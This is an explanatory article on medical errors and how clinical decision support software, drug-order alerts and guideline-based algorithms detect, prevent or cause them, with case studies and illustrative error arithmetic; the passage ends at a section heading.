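# Detecting, preventing and correcting errors when clinicians work with algorithms

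## Medical error and what a second check can do

A medical error is a wrong or omitted step in diagnosis or treatment, whether or not it harms the patient. For example, a doctor might prescribe penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it, or mistake a stroke for a migraine and send the patient home. Clinicians have long relied on other people to catch such errors, such as a pharmacist who queries a dose or a colleague who gives a second opinion. Decision support systems, which are software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient, now do part of this work. They range from pop-ups about drug allergies to language models (programs of the kind behind ChatGPT, which take in and produce ordinary text) that comment on a doctor's notes.

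The software also makes mistakes. It can warn about a prescription that is fine, miss a patient who is getting worse, or give confident advice that is wrong. Adding it to a clinician's work can therefore reduce or increase the number of errors, depending on a few quantities that researchers can measure.

### Error and harm

The usual definition of medical error comes from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. As quoted in StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, an error happens when someone fails to carry out a sound plan (the right drug, drawn up at the wrong dose) or carries out a wrong one (an antibiotic for a viral infection). An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. Many adverse events involve no error, as when a correctly chosen drug causes a reaction that nobody could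 have foreseen. An injury caused by an error is a preventable adverse event. A near miss is an error that could have injured the patient but didn't, either because somebody stepped in or by luck.

Diagnostic error is harder to define. The National Academy of Medicine defines it as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The World Health Organization uses the same definition, according to *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*, though no definition is universally accepted. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of patient records in 21 English general practices, used a narrower definition that counts only missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. If a patient's cancer at first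 causes only tiredness, a late diagnosis is an error under the Academy's definition, but under the narrower one it is an error only if something in the record should have prompted a test. The narrower definition suits the study of second checks better, because a checker mostly works from the same record as the clinician and can catch only what the evidence already shows.

Not all diagnostic errors harm patients. In the hospital cohort of *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of 347 patients (15%) had a diagnostic error. Of those 52, five suffered major harm, 38 suffered moderate or minor harm, and nine suffered none.

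### How much harm, and how anyone knows

Writers on diagnostic safety now most often cite the estimate in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) that 795,000 Americans die or are permanently disabled each year after a missed or delayed diagnosis. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and about 371,000 of the 795,000 are deaths. The researchers took the yearly number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases, using hospital discharges from 2012–2014 and cancer registries for 2014, and multiplied each by the share of patients seriously harmed by misdiagnosis in earlier studies. For stroke, they estimated about 952,000 cases, with a missed or late diagnosis in 17.5% of all cases and serious harm in 9.8% of all cases, or about 94,000 people. They used average error rates for less common vascular events, infections and cancers,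 which brought the total for those three disease groups to 603,000. Clinical studies attribute 75.8% of serious diagnostic harm to these groups, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate the harm from all diseases.

The harm rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Most studies of misdiagnosis record that a doctor missed the disease but not what happened to the patient. The team therefore started from a general figure, that 30.8% of diagnostic errors end in death or permanent disability, and adjusted it up or down for each disease. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, traced that figure to five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the five asked physicians to recall an error, which favours memorable, serious cases. Two searched records for signs of trouble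 and so included too many harmed patients. The fifth used voluntary incident reports and probably included too few. Without a comparison group of similar patients who got the right diagnosis, nobody can tell how many would have died anyway. The editorialists therefore prefer to say that diagnostic errors contributed to the harm. They also put more trust in the team's conservative calculation, which counts only each patient's principal diagnosis and gives 549,000.

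Emergency physicians have raised a different objection to a related estimate for emergency departments, published by researchers at Johns Hopkins. According to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the American College of Emergency Physicians and nine other organisations complained that the error rate came from European hospitals whose doctors train very differently. Newman-Toker and colleagues maintain that measured rates are similar in the United States, Britain and Western Europe.

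Counts of deaths from medical error of every kind vary even more. The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report, *To Err Is Human*, estimated 44,000 to 98,000 a year in American hospitals. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) reviewed the studies that the Institute had cited and confirmed its rate of adverse events, but found less support for its claim that about half were preventable. Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, called error the third leading cause of death in the country, at about 250,000 deaths a year. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, objected that the pair had simply combined rates from earlier studies. Healthy Debate (2019), a Canadian health magazine, reported that Shojania prefers a range of 15,000 to 35,000. StatPearls still repeats the third-leading-cause claim in 2026. Much of the variation arises because reviewers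 reading the same record often disagree about what was preventable. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, cite estimates of preventable deaths from 6% to 27% of all deaths in hospital.

Direct review of records gives more reliable evidence, but only for hospitals. For *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. Nurses screened each record for signs of possible harm, such as a documented fall, and physicians then reviewed the records they flagged. A quarter of the patients had been harmed in hospital, and about half of those had a longer stay, permanent injury, a life-saving intervention or death as a result. The physicians judged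 43% of the harmful events preventable, and 13% of patients had at least one preventable event. International figures look similar. A meta-analysis of 94 studies, summarised in *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*, found 8.6 adverse events per 100 admissions, 52.6% of them preventable.

Misdiagnosis contributes to serious harm in about half a million Americans each year, according to the estimate that has held up best to criticism. No one knows how many of them a correct diagnosis would have saved.

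### People will err, so the surroundings must catch it

The Institute of Medicine's committee argued that most errors do not come from careless individuals, and that argument has outlasted its numbers. *Global Trends and Forecast of the Burden of Adverse Effects* quotes its phrase "good people are working in bad systems". Safety specialists accordingly distinguish an active error, which a clinician makes at the bedside, from a latent error, a fault in equipment, staffing or procedure that may go unnoticed for years. Many also use the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard in a hospital is a slice with holes in it, and a patient comes to harm when the holes in several slices line up.

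A teaching case in a StatPearls chapter on error analysis (2025) describes a dosing error caught by a second check. A woman 34 weeks pregnant arrived at midnight with severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and needed magnesium sulfate to prevent a seizure. The hospital's regimen was awkward, with 4 g given into a vein and 5 g into each buttock. The order went verbally from the senior resident to the junior resident, and then to a nurse. The preparation chart on the wall had faded, so the nurse worked from memory, in a hurry, and got the dose wrong. Hospital protocol required her to recite the dose to a second nurse, who compared it with a printed chart and noticed the error. The senior resident heard the dose and noticed the error too, and they stopped the injection.

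Prevention, detection and correction are separate jobs in this story. Prevention means stopping anyone from making the error, as a legible chart might have done. Detection means noticing the error before it does harm, as the second nurse did. Correction means putting it right, which takes authority or persuasion as well as knowledge. If nobody had listened when the second nurse noticed the wrong dose, she would have detected the error without correcting it. Most of the time, decision support systems can also detect an error but not correct it themselves, because a clinician can usually dismiss what they display.

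The response to an error matters just as much. The hospital carried out a root cause analysis, which keeps asking why an error occurred until it reaches faults in the system. The pharmacy began supplying premixed solutions so that nurses no longer had to mix the drug on the ward. The analysis team also recommended that doctors enter every order into the computer, even urgent ones.

Correction can thus run in three loops. In the innermost loop, someone corrects the current case, for instance by stopping the injection and giving the patient the right dose. In the middle loop, the clinician changes what they do next time, such as by looking up the regimen instead of trusting memory. In the outermost loop, the institution changes the rule, the software or the model, which also protects patients whom that clinician will never meet. "Iterative" improvement means repeating the clinician's and the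 institution's loops, each time using the errors found since the last round. Repetition does not guarantee progress, because a clinician who sees the same useless warning every day learns to click it away, a habit known as alert fatigue.

Hospitals often fail to record and learn from errors, even those that injure people. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), staff asked hospitals what they had done about each harm event in the 2018 sample. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events appeared nowhere in the hospitals' reporting systems, and that reviewers could not tell whether another 16% did. The remaining 94 events were recorded. Reviewers had enough information to determine what happened next for 48 of them; hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after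 11. The most common reason for not recording an event was that staff did not regard it as harm. The inspector general asked the agency that runs Medicare to have its hospital inspectors prioritize the existing rule on learning from harm, but the recommendation was closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

Voluntary reporting can miss nearly all adverse events. *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery* cites a comparison of three detection methods in which systematic record review found 90.1% of 393 adverse events and voluntary reports found 1.0%. Software can log every warning it issues and every response, without anyone having to remember to file a report. The log does not show who was right when the clinician and the software disagreed, so someone still has to review those cases.

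### Rules, predictors and language models

How an institution can change its software depends on the kind of software. A fixed rule is a condition that somebody wrote down, such as showing a warning if the record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders amoxicillin. It gives the same answer every time, and when the answer is bad, a pharmacist can find the line responsible and edit it. A statistical predictor, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, takes its weights from past records. Its output is a probability, so the hospital must also choose the level at which it raises an alarm. A predictor can pick up accidental patterns: *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained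 a ruler. A predictor's accuracy can also drift as patients, practice or data change, which calls for anything from a simple recalibration to complete retraining. A language model can work with free text that neither of the others can use, and can raise an objection that no programmer foresaw. But it can invent facts, give different answers to the same question on different runs, and change its answer when someone reorders the clinical details, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier experiments. A hospital can rewrite the model's instructions or replace the model with a newer version, but it cannot edit a single faulty line, and it has to test the whole system again after each change.

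### The arithmetic of a second check

Whatever the software, the same sum decides whether it lowers the error rate. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong before the check. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of initially wrong decisions that become right after the advice, and *m* the misleading rate, the share of initially right decisions that become wrong after it. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*m*

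The left-hand term is the errors that survive the check, the right-hand term the errors that the check creates.

Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong (*e* = 10%), and the advice corrects 40 of those (*c* = 40%), leaving 60 errors. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trial. If the advice also turns 3% of the 900 right decisions into wrong ones (the misleading rate, *m*), it adds 27 errors, for a total of 87 and an error rate of 8.7%. If *m* is 5%, it adds 45 errors and the rate rises to 10.5%, which is worse than with no check. The check leaves the error rate unchanged when *ec* = (1 − *e*)*m*, which here means *m* is about 4.4%.

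Because right decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, the correction rate must be nine times the misleading rate just to break even. The required ratio is higher for better clinicians. For a specialist who errs in 2% of cases, the same 40% correction rate reduces errors overall only if the misleading rate is below 0.8%. For a novice who errs in 30%, the misleading rate can reach 17% before the advice does more harm than good. The same program could therefore help in a rural clinic and do harm in a specialist department.

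The correction rate is itself the chance that the check detects an error and proposes the right remedy, multiplied by the chance that the clinician accepts the advice. The rate is 40% if software detects 80% of errors and clinicians accept its advice half the time, or if it detects half and they accept its advice 80% of the time. In the first case, developers should look at how and when the advice appears, and in the second, at which errors the software misses. Amoei and colleagues argue that a second reasoner reduces error only to the extent that it fails differently from the first, so errors that the clinician and algorithm share go uncorrected.

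The misleading rate also depends on acceptance, because bad advice does harm only when someone follows it. Suppose the software notices 80% of errors and wrongly objects to 6% of right decisions, and clinicians accept half of its advice, whether good or bad. This gives the 8.7% error rate above. If they accept all of it, the rate falls to 7.4%, which doubles the benefit. But if the software wrongly objects to 10% of right decisions, the error rate is 10.5% when clinicians accept half of its advice and 11% when they accept all of it, which doubles the harm. Telling clinicians to trust the software more therefore only magnifies the effect it already has. Selective acceptance can help more. With the 6% software, clinicians who accept half of the good advice but only a fifth of the bad bring the error rate down to about 7.1%. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output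 despite evidence that should lead one to reject it, makes such selectivity harder.

The formula gives every error the same weight, so it counts a check that corrects ten trivial errors and introduces one fatal one as an improvement. It also treats *e* as fixed, although *e* will fall over the months if clinicians learn from the advice and may rise if they come to rely on it. A trial that measures only the final error rate over a few weeks can detect neither differences in severity nor these longer-term changes.

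### Better decisions and better outcomes

Most evaluations of decision support report process measures, which describe what clinicians did, such as the share of treatment plans that reviewers judge appropriate. These can diverge from the outcomes patients care about, such as recovery, admission to hospital and death. Kelly and colleagues, who then worked at Google Health and DeepMind, cite a randomised trial of software that interpreted cardiotocographs, the traces of a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. The trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies, which they present as a warning that more accurate interpretation does not necessarily leave patients better off.

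This is partly because many errors do no lasting harm, so correcting them does not change measured outcomes. Even a correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time and an effective treatment exists. For ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery, Newman-Toker and colleagues cite evidence that patients with a correct initial diagnosis die or suffer disability about five times less often. Diagnosing a cancer a few weeks earlier may make little difference if it has already spread widely.

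Trials may also be too small to detect a change in serious harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that misdiagnosis causes serious harm in about 0.08% of visits. In a trial with 10,000 visits in each arm, that would mean about eight such patients without the software and four with it if the software halved the harm. Chance alone can produce a difference of that size. Inappropriate treatment plans are more common, perhaps tens of per cent of all plans, so a trial of the same size can measure a change in their share quite precisely. If a trial finds better decisions but no difference in deaths, the software may have no benefit, or the trial may have included too few patients to show one.

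A process measure can also improve while patients fare worse, if it counts only one kind of error. The estimate of 795,000 counts missed and delayed diagnoses but leaves out the harm from needless tests and from treating disease that would never have caused trouble. Software that urged doctors to order a scan for every headache would find some strokes and tumours earlier and score very well on missed and delayed diagnoses, but patients with incidental findings would have biopsies they did not need.

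## Drug alerts in electronic prescribing

In a hospital with computerised order entry, a doctor types a drug order into the patient's electronic record instead of writing it on a paper chart. Nobody has to decipher handwriting, and software can check the order before anyone acts on it. Most of these checks are fixed rules. Hospitals have used them for decades, so researchers have had time to study both the errors the software prevents and the errors it causes.

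### From the order to the bedside

Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient with pneumonia. The screen lists drugs, doses and frequencies, often with one option already filled in. The doctor can no longer forget to state a dose, but can click on the wrong line or leave a preset frequency that doesn't suit the patient. The software then compares the order with the patient's record. An allergy check catches a drug to which the record lists an allergy. A dose check catches an amount above a set limit, which may depend on age, weight or kidney function. An interaction check catches a drug that is dangerous in combination with one the patient already takes. These checks miss an allergy that nobody recorded, and they don't detect that a reasonable dose of amoxicillin was ordered for the wrong patient.

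A pharmacist reviews the order next and can ask whether the drug makes sense for this patient. Finally, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the packet. The scan catches the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it compares the packet only with the order, so if the order is wrong, the scan will still show a match.

*A cluster randomized trial evaluating electronic prescribing in an ambulatory care setting* cites a large hospital study in which 56% of the errors behind preventable drug injuries arose at ordering, 34% when staff gave the drug, and the rest at transcription and dispensing. Checks on the order cannot prevent errors made when giving the drug. PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a woman in an emergency department whose doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug. The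 nurse misread this as 8,000 mg, which takes 32 vials instead of four, and gave it. The patient died within minutes of the infusion.

### Fewer errors, and new ones

The best-known early evaluation comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) counted serious medication errors that reached patients. According to PSNet, the study covered six units, two of them in intensive care. After the hospital introduced order entry, the rate fell 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Half of the units also changed their pharmacists' role, which brought no further benefit.

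Most of that fall came from errors that could have hurt someone but hadn't. These dropped by 84%, from 5.99 to 0.98 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable injuries dropped by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, which could easily be due to chance. The software may have been better at catching the least harmful errors, or the study may have been too small to detect a real fall in injuries. The before-and-after comparison also didn't include units without the software, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

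A later study, *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, did include control wards. Serious prescribing errors fell by 44%, from 0.25 to 0.14 per admission, on the wards that introduced the software, and did not change significantly on the control wards. About two-thirds of the fall came from procedural errors, such as incomplete or unclear orders, which dropped from 81 in 1,053 admissions to three in 629. Clinical errors, such as the wrong drug or dose, fell from 0.17 to 0.13 per admission, which could be due to chance. Order entry clearly makes doctors complete the form, but there is weaker evidence that it leads them to choose better treatment.

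Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to look for errors that the software itself made possible. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, studied a teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of the system's users, ran focus groups, interviewed staff and watched them at work. They identified 22 types of error risk. For example, the screen showed the doses the pharmacy stocked, so if the pharmacy kept 10 mg tablets, a doctor could mistake 10 mg for the usual dose. The system also handled related tasks in separate places, so a doctor could order a new dose without cancelling the old one. Fragmented displays prevented doctors from seeing all of a patient's drugs together.

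Critics quickly objected to the study, telling American Medical News (2005) that the researchers had examined a single site, with a system first developed in the late 1960s. AHRQ also warned against generalising from one hospital and one product. More fundamentally, the researchers collected risks that staff had observed and did not compare the number of injuries with that under paper charts. Their findings are therefore compatible with those from Boston, since a system can prevent many old errors, add some new ones and still leave patients better off.

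*Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that software causes between 1.2% and 34.8% of all medication errors, depending partly on how researchers looked for them. Some hospitals may even have become more dangerous for a time. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review of drug safety in emergency care, mentions a hospital where the death rate rose after it introduced order entry. The review attributes the rise to a false sense of security, though the timing alone doesn't prove that order entry caused it.

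A preset value can turn a correct decision into a wrong order without any bad advice from the system. *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) discusses the case of a 33-year-old man with epilepsy who was to go home on 500 mg of phenytoin once a day, as the resident's own note recorded. The order screen was preset to three times a day, and the resident, who didn't know the system well, didn't change it. The resident also overrode an alert about the high dose. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a similar alert, and the community pharmacy didn't question the prescription. After two days at triple the intended dose, the man had trouble walking, and his mother rang the hospital. The hospital then changed the preset frequency to once a day.

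How often doctors leave a wrong preset time in place depends heavily on the system's design. Baysari and colleagues compared two commercial systems and found 17 such errors per 100 admissions with one and three per 100 with the other.

### Why clinicians dismiss warnings

Overrides like the resident's are common. Harvard Gazette's *Clinicians override most medication safety alerts* (2009) describes a study of 3.5 million electronic prescriptions that 2,872 clinicians wrote for outpatients in the first nine months of 2006. About one prescription in 15 raised an alert, and clinicians overrode most of these alerts. Baysari cites override rates of up to 95%.

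Clinicians who override many alerts aren't necessarily careless. In the Boston area, 1,718 outpatient clinicians overrode 52% of some 157,000 alerts, and 53% of those overrides were clinically appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. So they wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts they saw. Whether an override is appropriate also varies with the kind of alert. At one hospital, clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. PSNet reports that nearly all their overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, but that most overrides of warnings about a patient's age or kidney function were not. The hospital would do well to loosen its allergy rules and find out why doctors ignore the kidney warnings, two problems it could not have identified from an overall override rate.

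Because of alert fatigue, an extra warning can lower safety even when some of the errors it detects are real. Suppose, for illustration, that software raises 100 alerts a week, of which 10 point to real errors, and doctors act on eight of those 10. The hospital then adds a rule that raises another 200 alerts, four of them about real errors. If doctors who now face 300 alerts act on only half of the 14 that point to real errors, they correct seven errors a week instead of eight. A hospital judging a new rule therefore has to consider how it would affect doctors' responses to existing alerts, as well as which errors it would detect.

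How fatigue develops is less certain. PSNet says that it grows with exposure to alerts, but in a primary care study PSNet also summarises, clinicians overrode more alerts when a single patient triggered several, and not when their workload was heavier or they had seen the same alert before. If that finding holds generally, hospitals should worry most about patients with many drugs and many diagnoses, who trigger the most alerts and could be harmed most by a missed one.

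One such patient was a two-year-old boy at Stanford's children's hospital, whose record listed an allergy to a sulfonamide antibiotic. Staff overrode more than 100 alerts in a month about possible reactions to other drugs. According to HealthExec's *Study examines negative consequences of EHR alert fatigue*, no good evidence supported these alerts, and the researchers who described the case linked them to the boy's complications.

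Baysari recommends starting with a few types of alert, because hospitals find it hard to agree later on which ones to remove. Hospitals can also make rules more specific, for example by showing pregnancy warnings only for pregnant patients or by taking recent laboratory results into account. Less serious information can appear as an on-screen link that doctors don't have to dismiss. Hospitals can also grade alerts by severity, as the language model in Nairobi does with traffic-light colours, but experts often disagree about which interactions are severe. Hiding kidney warnings from kidney specialists would interrupt them less, but would also remove a reminder when they forget something.

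Some alerts reach the wrong person. Baysari and colleagues watched ward rounds and found that the doctor at the keyboard had often not chosen the drug, and that alerts didn't start a conversation with the senior doctor who had. Better wording would make little difference in these cases. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) describe proposals to send certain alerts instead to pharmacists, who may have more time to assess them and the standing to phone the prescriber.

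### Thirty-nine pills

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a colonoscopy. One of his usual drugs was the antibiotic Septra, which he took as one 160 mg pill per dose. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that a simple input error changed the dose to 38.5 pills, or 6,160 mg.

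The software flagged the dose as excessive at each stage. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that each time, someone decided to keep the dose, essentially because everyone trusted the electronic record. PSNet recounts that colleagues had advised the doctor who placed the order to "just ignore the alerts".

The order reached a nurse who had worked at the hospital for 10 months. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought that 39 pills seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy. She scanned the first pill instead, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39. She thought the boy might be in a research programme and gave him all the pills. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) reports that staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety,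 mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over.

The software had detected this error and the nurse had suspected it, but nobody corrected it. Her scan couldn't settle her doubt because it compared the pill with the order, and she doubted the order itself. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), which then investigated accidents in England's health service, distinguishes checking from verification in its report on a similar case. Checking compares the prepared drug with the prescription, while verification compares the prescription with a standard, such as the recommended dose for a child of that weight. HSIB found that hospitals did not make this difference explicit.

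In the English case, a four-year-old girl with heart disease needed dalteparin, a drug against blood clots. Her doctors agreed on 100 units per kilogram twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kg, so the prescriber worked out 1,520 units by hand and rounded it to 1,500. But the order went through the electronic system as 15,000 units because the prescriber had not made a change that the dose field required. Neither the software nor the people who approved, dispensed, checked and gave the drug caught the error. The girl received five doses over one weekend, each ten times the intended amount, and a scan later showed a new bleed in her brain.

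HSIB found that no standard defined which safety functions a prescribing system must have for use with children. One such function is fixed doses for each weight range, so that the prescriber would not have to enter an individually calculated amount. The nurses saw themselves as the last barrier and felt accountable for the error, although the prescription had already got past several colleagues and a computer.

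Additional checks protect patients less when each one relies on the last. If three independent checks each catch 80% of errors, only 0.8% of errors get through all three. If the second and third checkers simply assume that the first was right, 20% get through. In San Francisco, the confirmation on the scanner even gave the nurse a reason to discount her own suspicion. A second source that didn't depend on the order, such as the usual dose of Septra, would have helped her more.

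Robert Wachter, the head of hospital medicine at UCSF, centered a book about digital medicine on the overdose. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he says that patients are far safer with computers than without them, but that manufacturers should involve clinicians much more in design. He points to Boeing, where engineers sit behind pilots for thousands of hours of testing before the company releases a cockpit.

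### Finding and repairing faults in the software

Testing can't anticipate everything, so hospitals also need to find faults in systems that are already running. Kinlay and colleagues interviewed 15 clinicians and 10 members of the teams that maintained the electronic record at three Sydney hospitals in 2020 and 2021. The interviewees said that clinicians, in the course of their work, found most of the errors the software caused. A pharmacist might notice one while reviewing a patient's drugs, or a nurse while preparing a dose. This is especially hard for nurses, who have to guess what the doctor meant from an order that may look normal.

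Hospitals that rely on clinicians remain unaware of most such errors. Kinlay and colleagues cite an earlier study at two hospitals in which researchers found 493 errors caused by the software. Staff had been aware of 13% of them.

When a clinician in Sydney reported a fault, the informatics team could search the electronic record to see whether it recurred elsewhere, and change the design. Doctors had been prescribing antibiotics without noticing that the system had preset the first dose for hours later, so the team added an alert when the start time was more than an hour away. It added another alert for doctors ordering a second blood thinner for a patient already on one. The team also rearranged the display of warfarin orders so that doctors could read them in date order. Unlike the change to the warfarin display, the two new alerts add to the number doctors see, and so to alert fatigue.

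Redesign also produced new errors. The hospitals couldn't change some parts of the commercial software, so they trained staff to work around the faults there, but new staff who hadn't been trained made the same mistakes. Some experienced users copied drug lists from earlier admissions without asking patients what they were taking now. The interviews show how these hospitals went about fixing problems, but Kinlay and colleagues did not measure whether error rates fell.

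Even a simple fault can persist for decades if nobody reports it. *Hybrid electronic record* (Kruse, Smith and Clarke, 2024) examined 1,661 prescriptions for patients going home after cataract surgery at four state hospitals in South Africa. The hospital with electronic prescriptions had 101 errors per 100 prescriptions, against about 50 at the hospital where doctors wrote by hand. Half of the electronic errors were failures to state which eye to treat, because the software had been built for drugs in general and had no field for it. Kruse and colleagues calculated that adding fields for the eye and for the dose of ointment would cut the rate from 101 to 33. Comparable simple repairs at the handwriting hospital would cut its rate only to 44, because its errors were much more varied. The computer department could have added the fields quickly, but no user had told it about the problem in the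 20 years since the system began.

A repair elsewhere can also make a harmless habit dangerous. A nurse in Pennsylvania discovered that a button marked "No Print" was cancelling patients' prescriptions at the pharmacy, according to the Patient Safety Authority's *Newsletter June 2024* (2024). Staff had long used the button to change the directions for a drug when the patient didn't need a refill. The habit did no harm until more pharmacies connected their computers to the hospital's and began to receive the cancellations.

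Incident reports can help programmers find and repair such faults only if they contain enough detail, such as which screen or setting led to a wrong dose. Researchers reviewed 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six sites, and 51.9% were related to order-entry software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use*. The most common problems included orders that never reached the right place, wrong doses and duplicate orders. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* notes that the researchers could assign a cause in only 31% of the cases because the reports varied so much in format and quality.

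The software's log can fill some of the gaps. If a doctor orders a drug for one patient, cancels it within minutes and then orders the same drug for another patient, the first order was probably for the wrong person. Hospitals can count these retracted and re-entered orders automatically and see whether the count falls after they add patient photographs or ask doctors to confirm the patient's name. The method finds only errors that doctors noticed themselves, but it works as a measure of risk as long as unnoticed errors rise and fall with the noticed ones.

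Logs can also show which alerts are worth keeping. In one project that PSNet summarises, researchers used an automated search to identify antibiotic overdoses, many of which had reached patients and caused symptoms. They used the results to refine the alerts and remove some useless ones. Many hospitals don't look at such data. For *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, Zheng, Van Dort and colleagues (2021) asked 18 staff at six Australian hospitals how well their alerts worked. Most of the staff were pharmacists who ran or maintained the ordering system. Only two gave a positive answer, and none could support an opinion with data such as an override rate.

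### Checks that learn from past prescriptions

MedAware, a commercial program, uses machine learning instead of fixed rules to look for prescriptions that are unusual for a patient of that kind. Dark Daily, a trade newsletter, reports on an evaluation that included "time-dependent" alerts, which concern changes in a patient's condition after the prescription. Of these, 68% came only from MedAware. The researchers projected that each alert could save about $61, nearly all of it by preventing injuries. An alert that no other system raises may be a valuable discovery or an irrelevant interruption, so it also matters how many of the additional alerts were correct.

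Amazon Pharmacy developed a language model called MEDIC to turn doctors' directions into instructions for patients. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers trained it on pharmacy data, including 1,000 expert-annotated directions, and compared its wording with that of human pharmacists. It did well, though a broader model trained on 1.5 million prescriptions scored higher on standard measures of translation accuracy. These scores mostly measure how similar the wording is, but a one-word difference can double the dose, as when "take one tablet daily" becomes "take one tablet twice daily". To judge whether either model makes prescriptions safer, the pharmacy would have to count the wrong directions that reach patients with and without it.

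## Clinical guidelines turned into algorithms

A clinical guideline is a published recommendation on how to manage a condition. Software built on a guideline can lead a clinician through the examination, tests and diagnosis before they choose a treatment, whereas checks on drug orders come afterward. The software therefore works mainly by preventing errors. Programs on tablet computers for the care of sick children in East Africa are among the best-tested examples.

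### From a chart booklet to a decision tree

More than 100 countries use Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), a World Health Organization booklet of charts for treating sick children, but clinicians often don't follow it. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that clinicians carry out about half of the recommended assessments, and that over 60% of children's outpatient visits in sub-Saharan Africa end with an antibiotic, often unnecessarily.

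The booklet is part of the problem. Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues (2017) point out in *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* that, for a child with a fever and no other symptoms, the 2014 edition recommends an antibiotic if the cause is bacterial but doesn't explain how to tell. Clinicians used to treat every such child for malaria. Once rapid tests began to rule malaria out, they gave antibiotics instead.

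ePOCT+ is a decision tree on a tablet that fills such gaps. Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023), in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*, describe how they built it. They started from the WHO booklet and an earlier algorithm, and added national guidelines for complaints that the booklet leaves out, such as injuries and abdominal pain. They then had to turn prose into conditions that are either true or false. A phrase such as "difficulty breathing" is enough for an experienced doctor, but a program needs a sign that a nurse can check and a threshold for it.

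The developers dropped some useful clinical signs at this step. Capillary refill time, how quickly colour returns to skin after it is pressed, helps predict severe illness. But Tanzanian health workers doubted they could measure it in their clinics, and the developers left it out.

The value of a sign also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a sign is five times as likely in children with bacterial pneumonia as in children without it. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of disease by five. If 20% of coughing children have bacterial pneumonia, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56%. If only 5% have it, the odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19, a probability of 21%, and about four in five children given antibiotics because of the sign would not need them. Few mildly ill children older than two months need antibiotics, so the developers added a blood test to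 several branches of the tree.

Thirteen clinicians reviewed the draft, and a Tanzanian expert panel then debated the branches with new content and voted on them. Programmers can introduce further errors by misreading a flowchart that doctors drew, so the team wrote an editor in which clinicians assemble the tree themselves by dragging boxes. The software then converts the tree for the tablet. Team members ran more than 500 invented cases through the program to check that it gave the intended advice.

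Tests with real patients exposed different problems. In one clinic, someone carried in a child with convulsions during another child's consultation. The clinician put the tablet aside and gave the wrong antibiotic at the wrong dose. The developers added an emergency button that opens the right instructions from any screen. They also added alternative drugs for clinics that had run out of the recommended one.

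### One child with a fever

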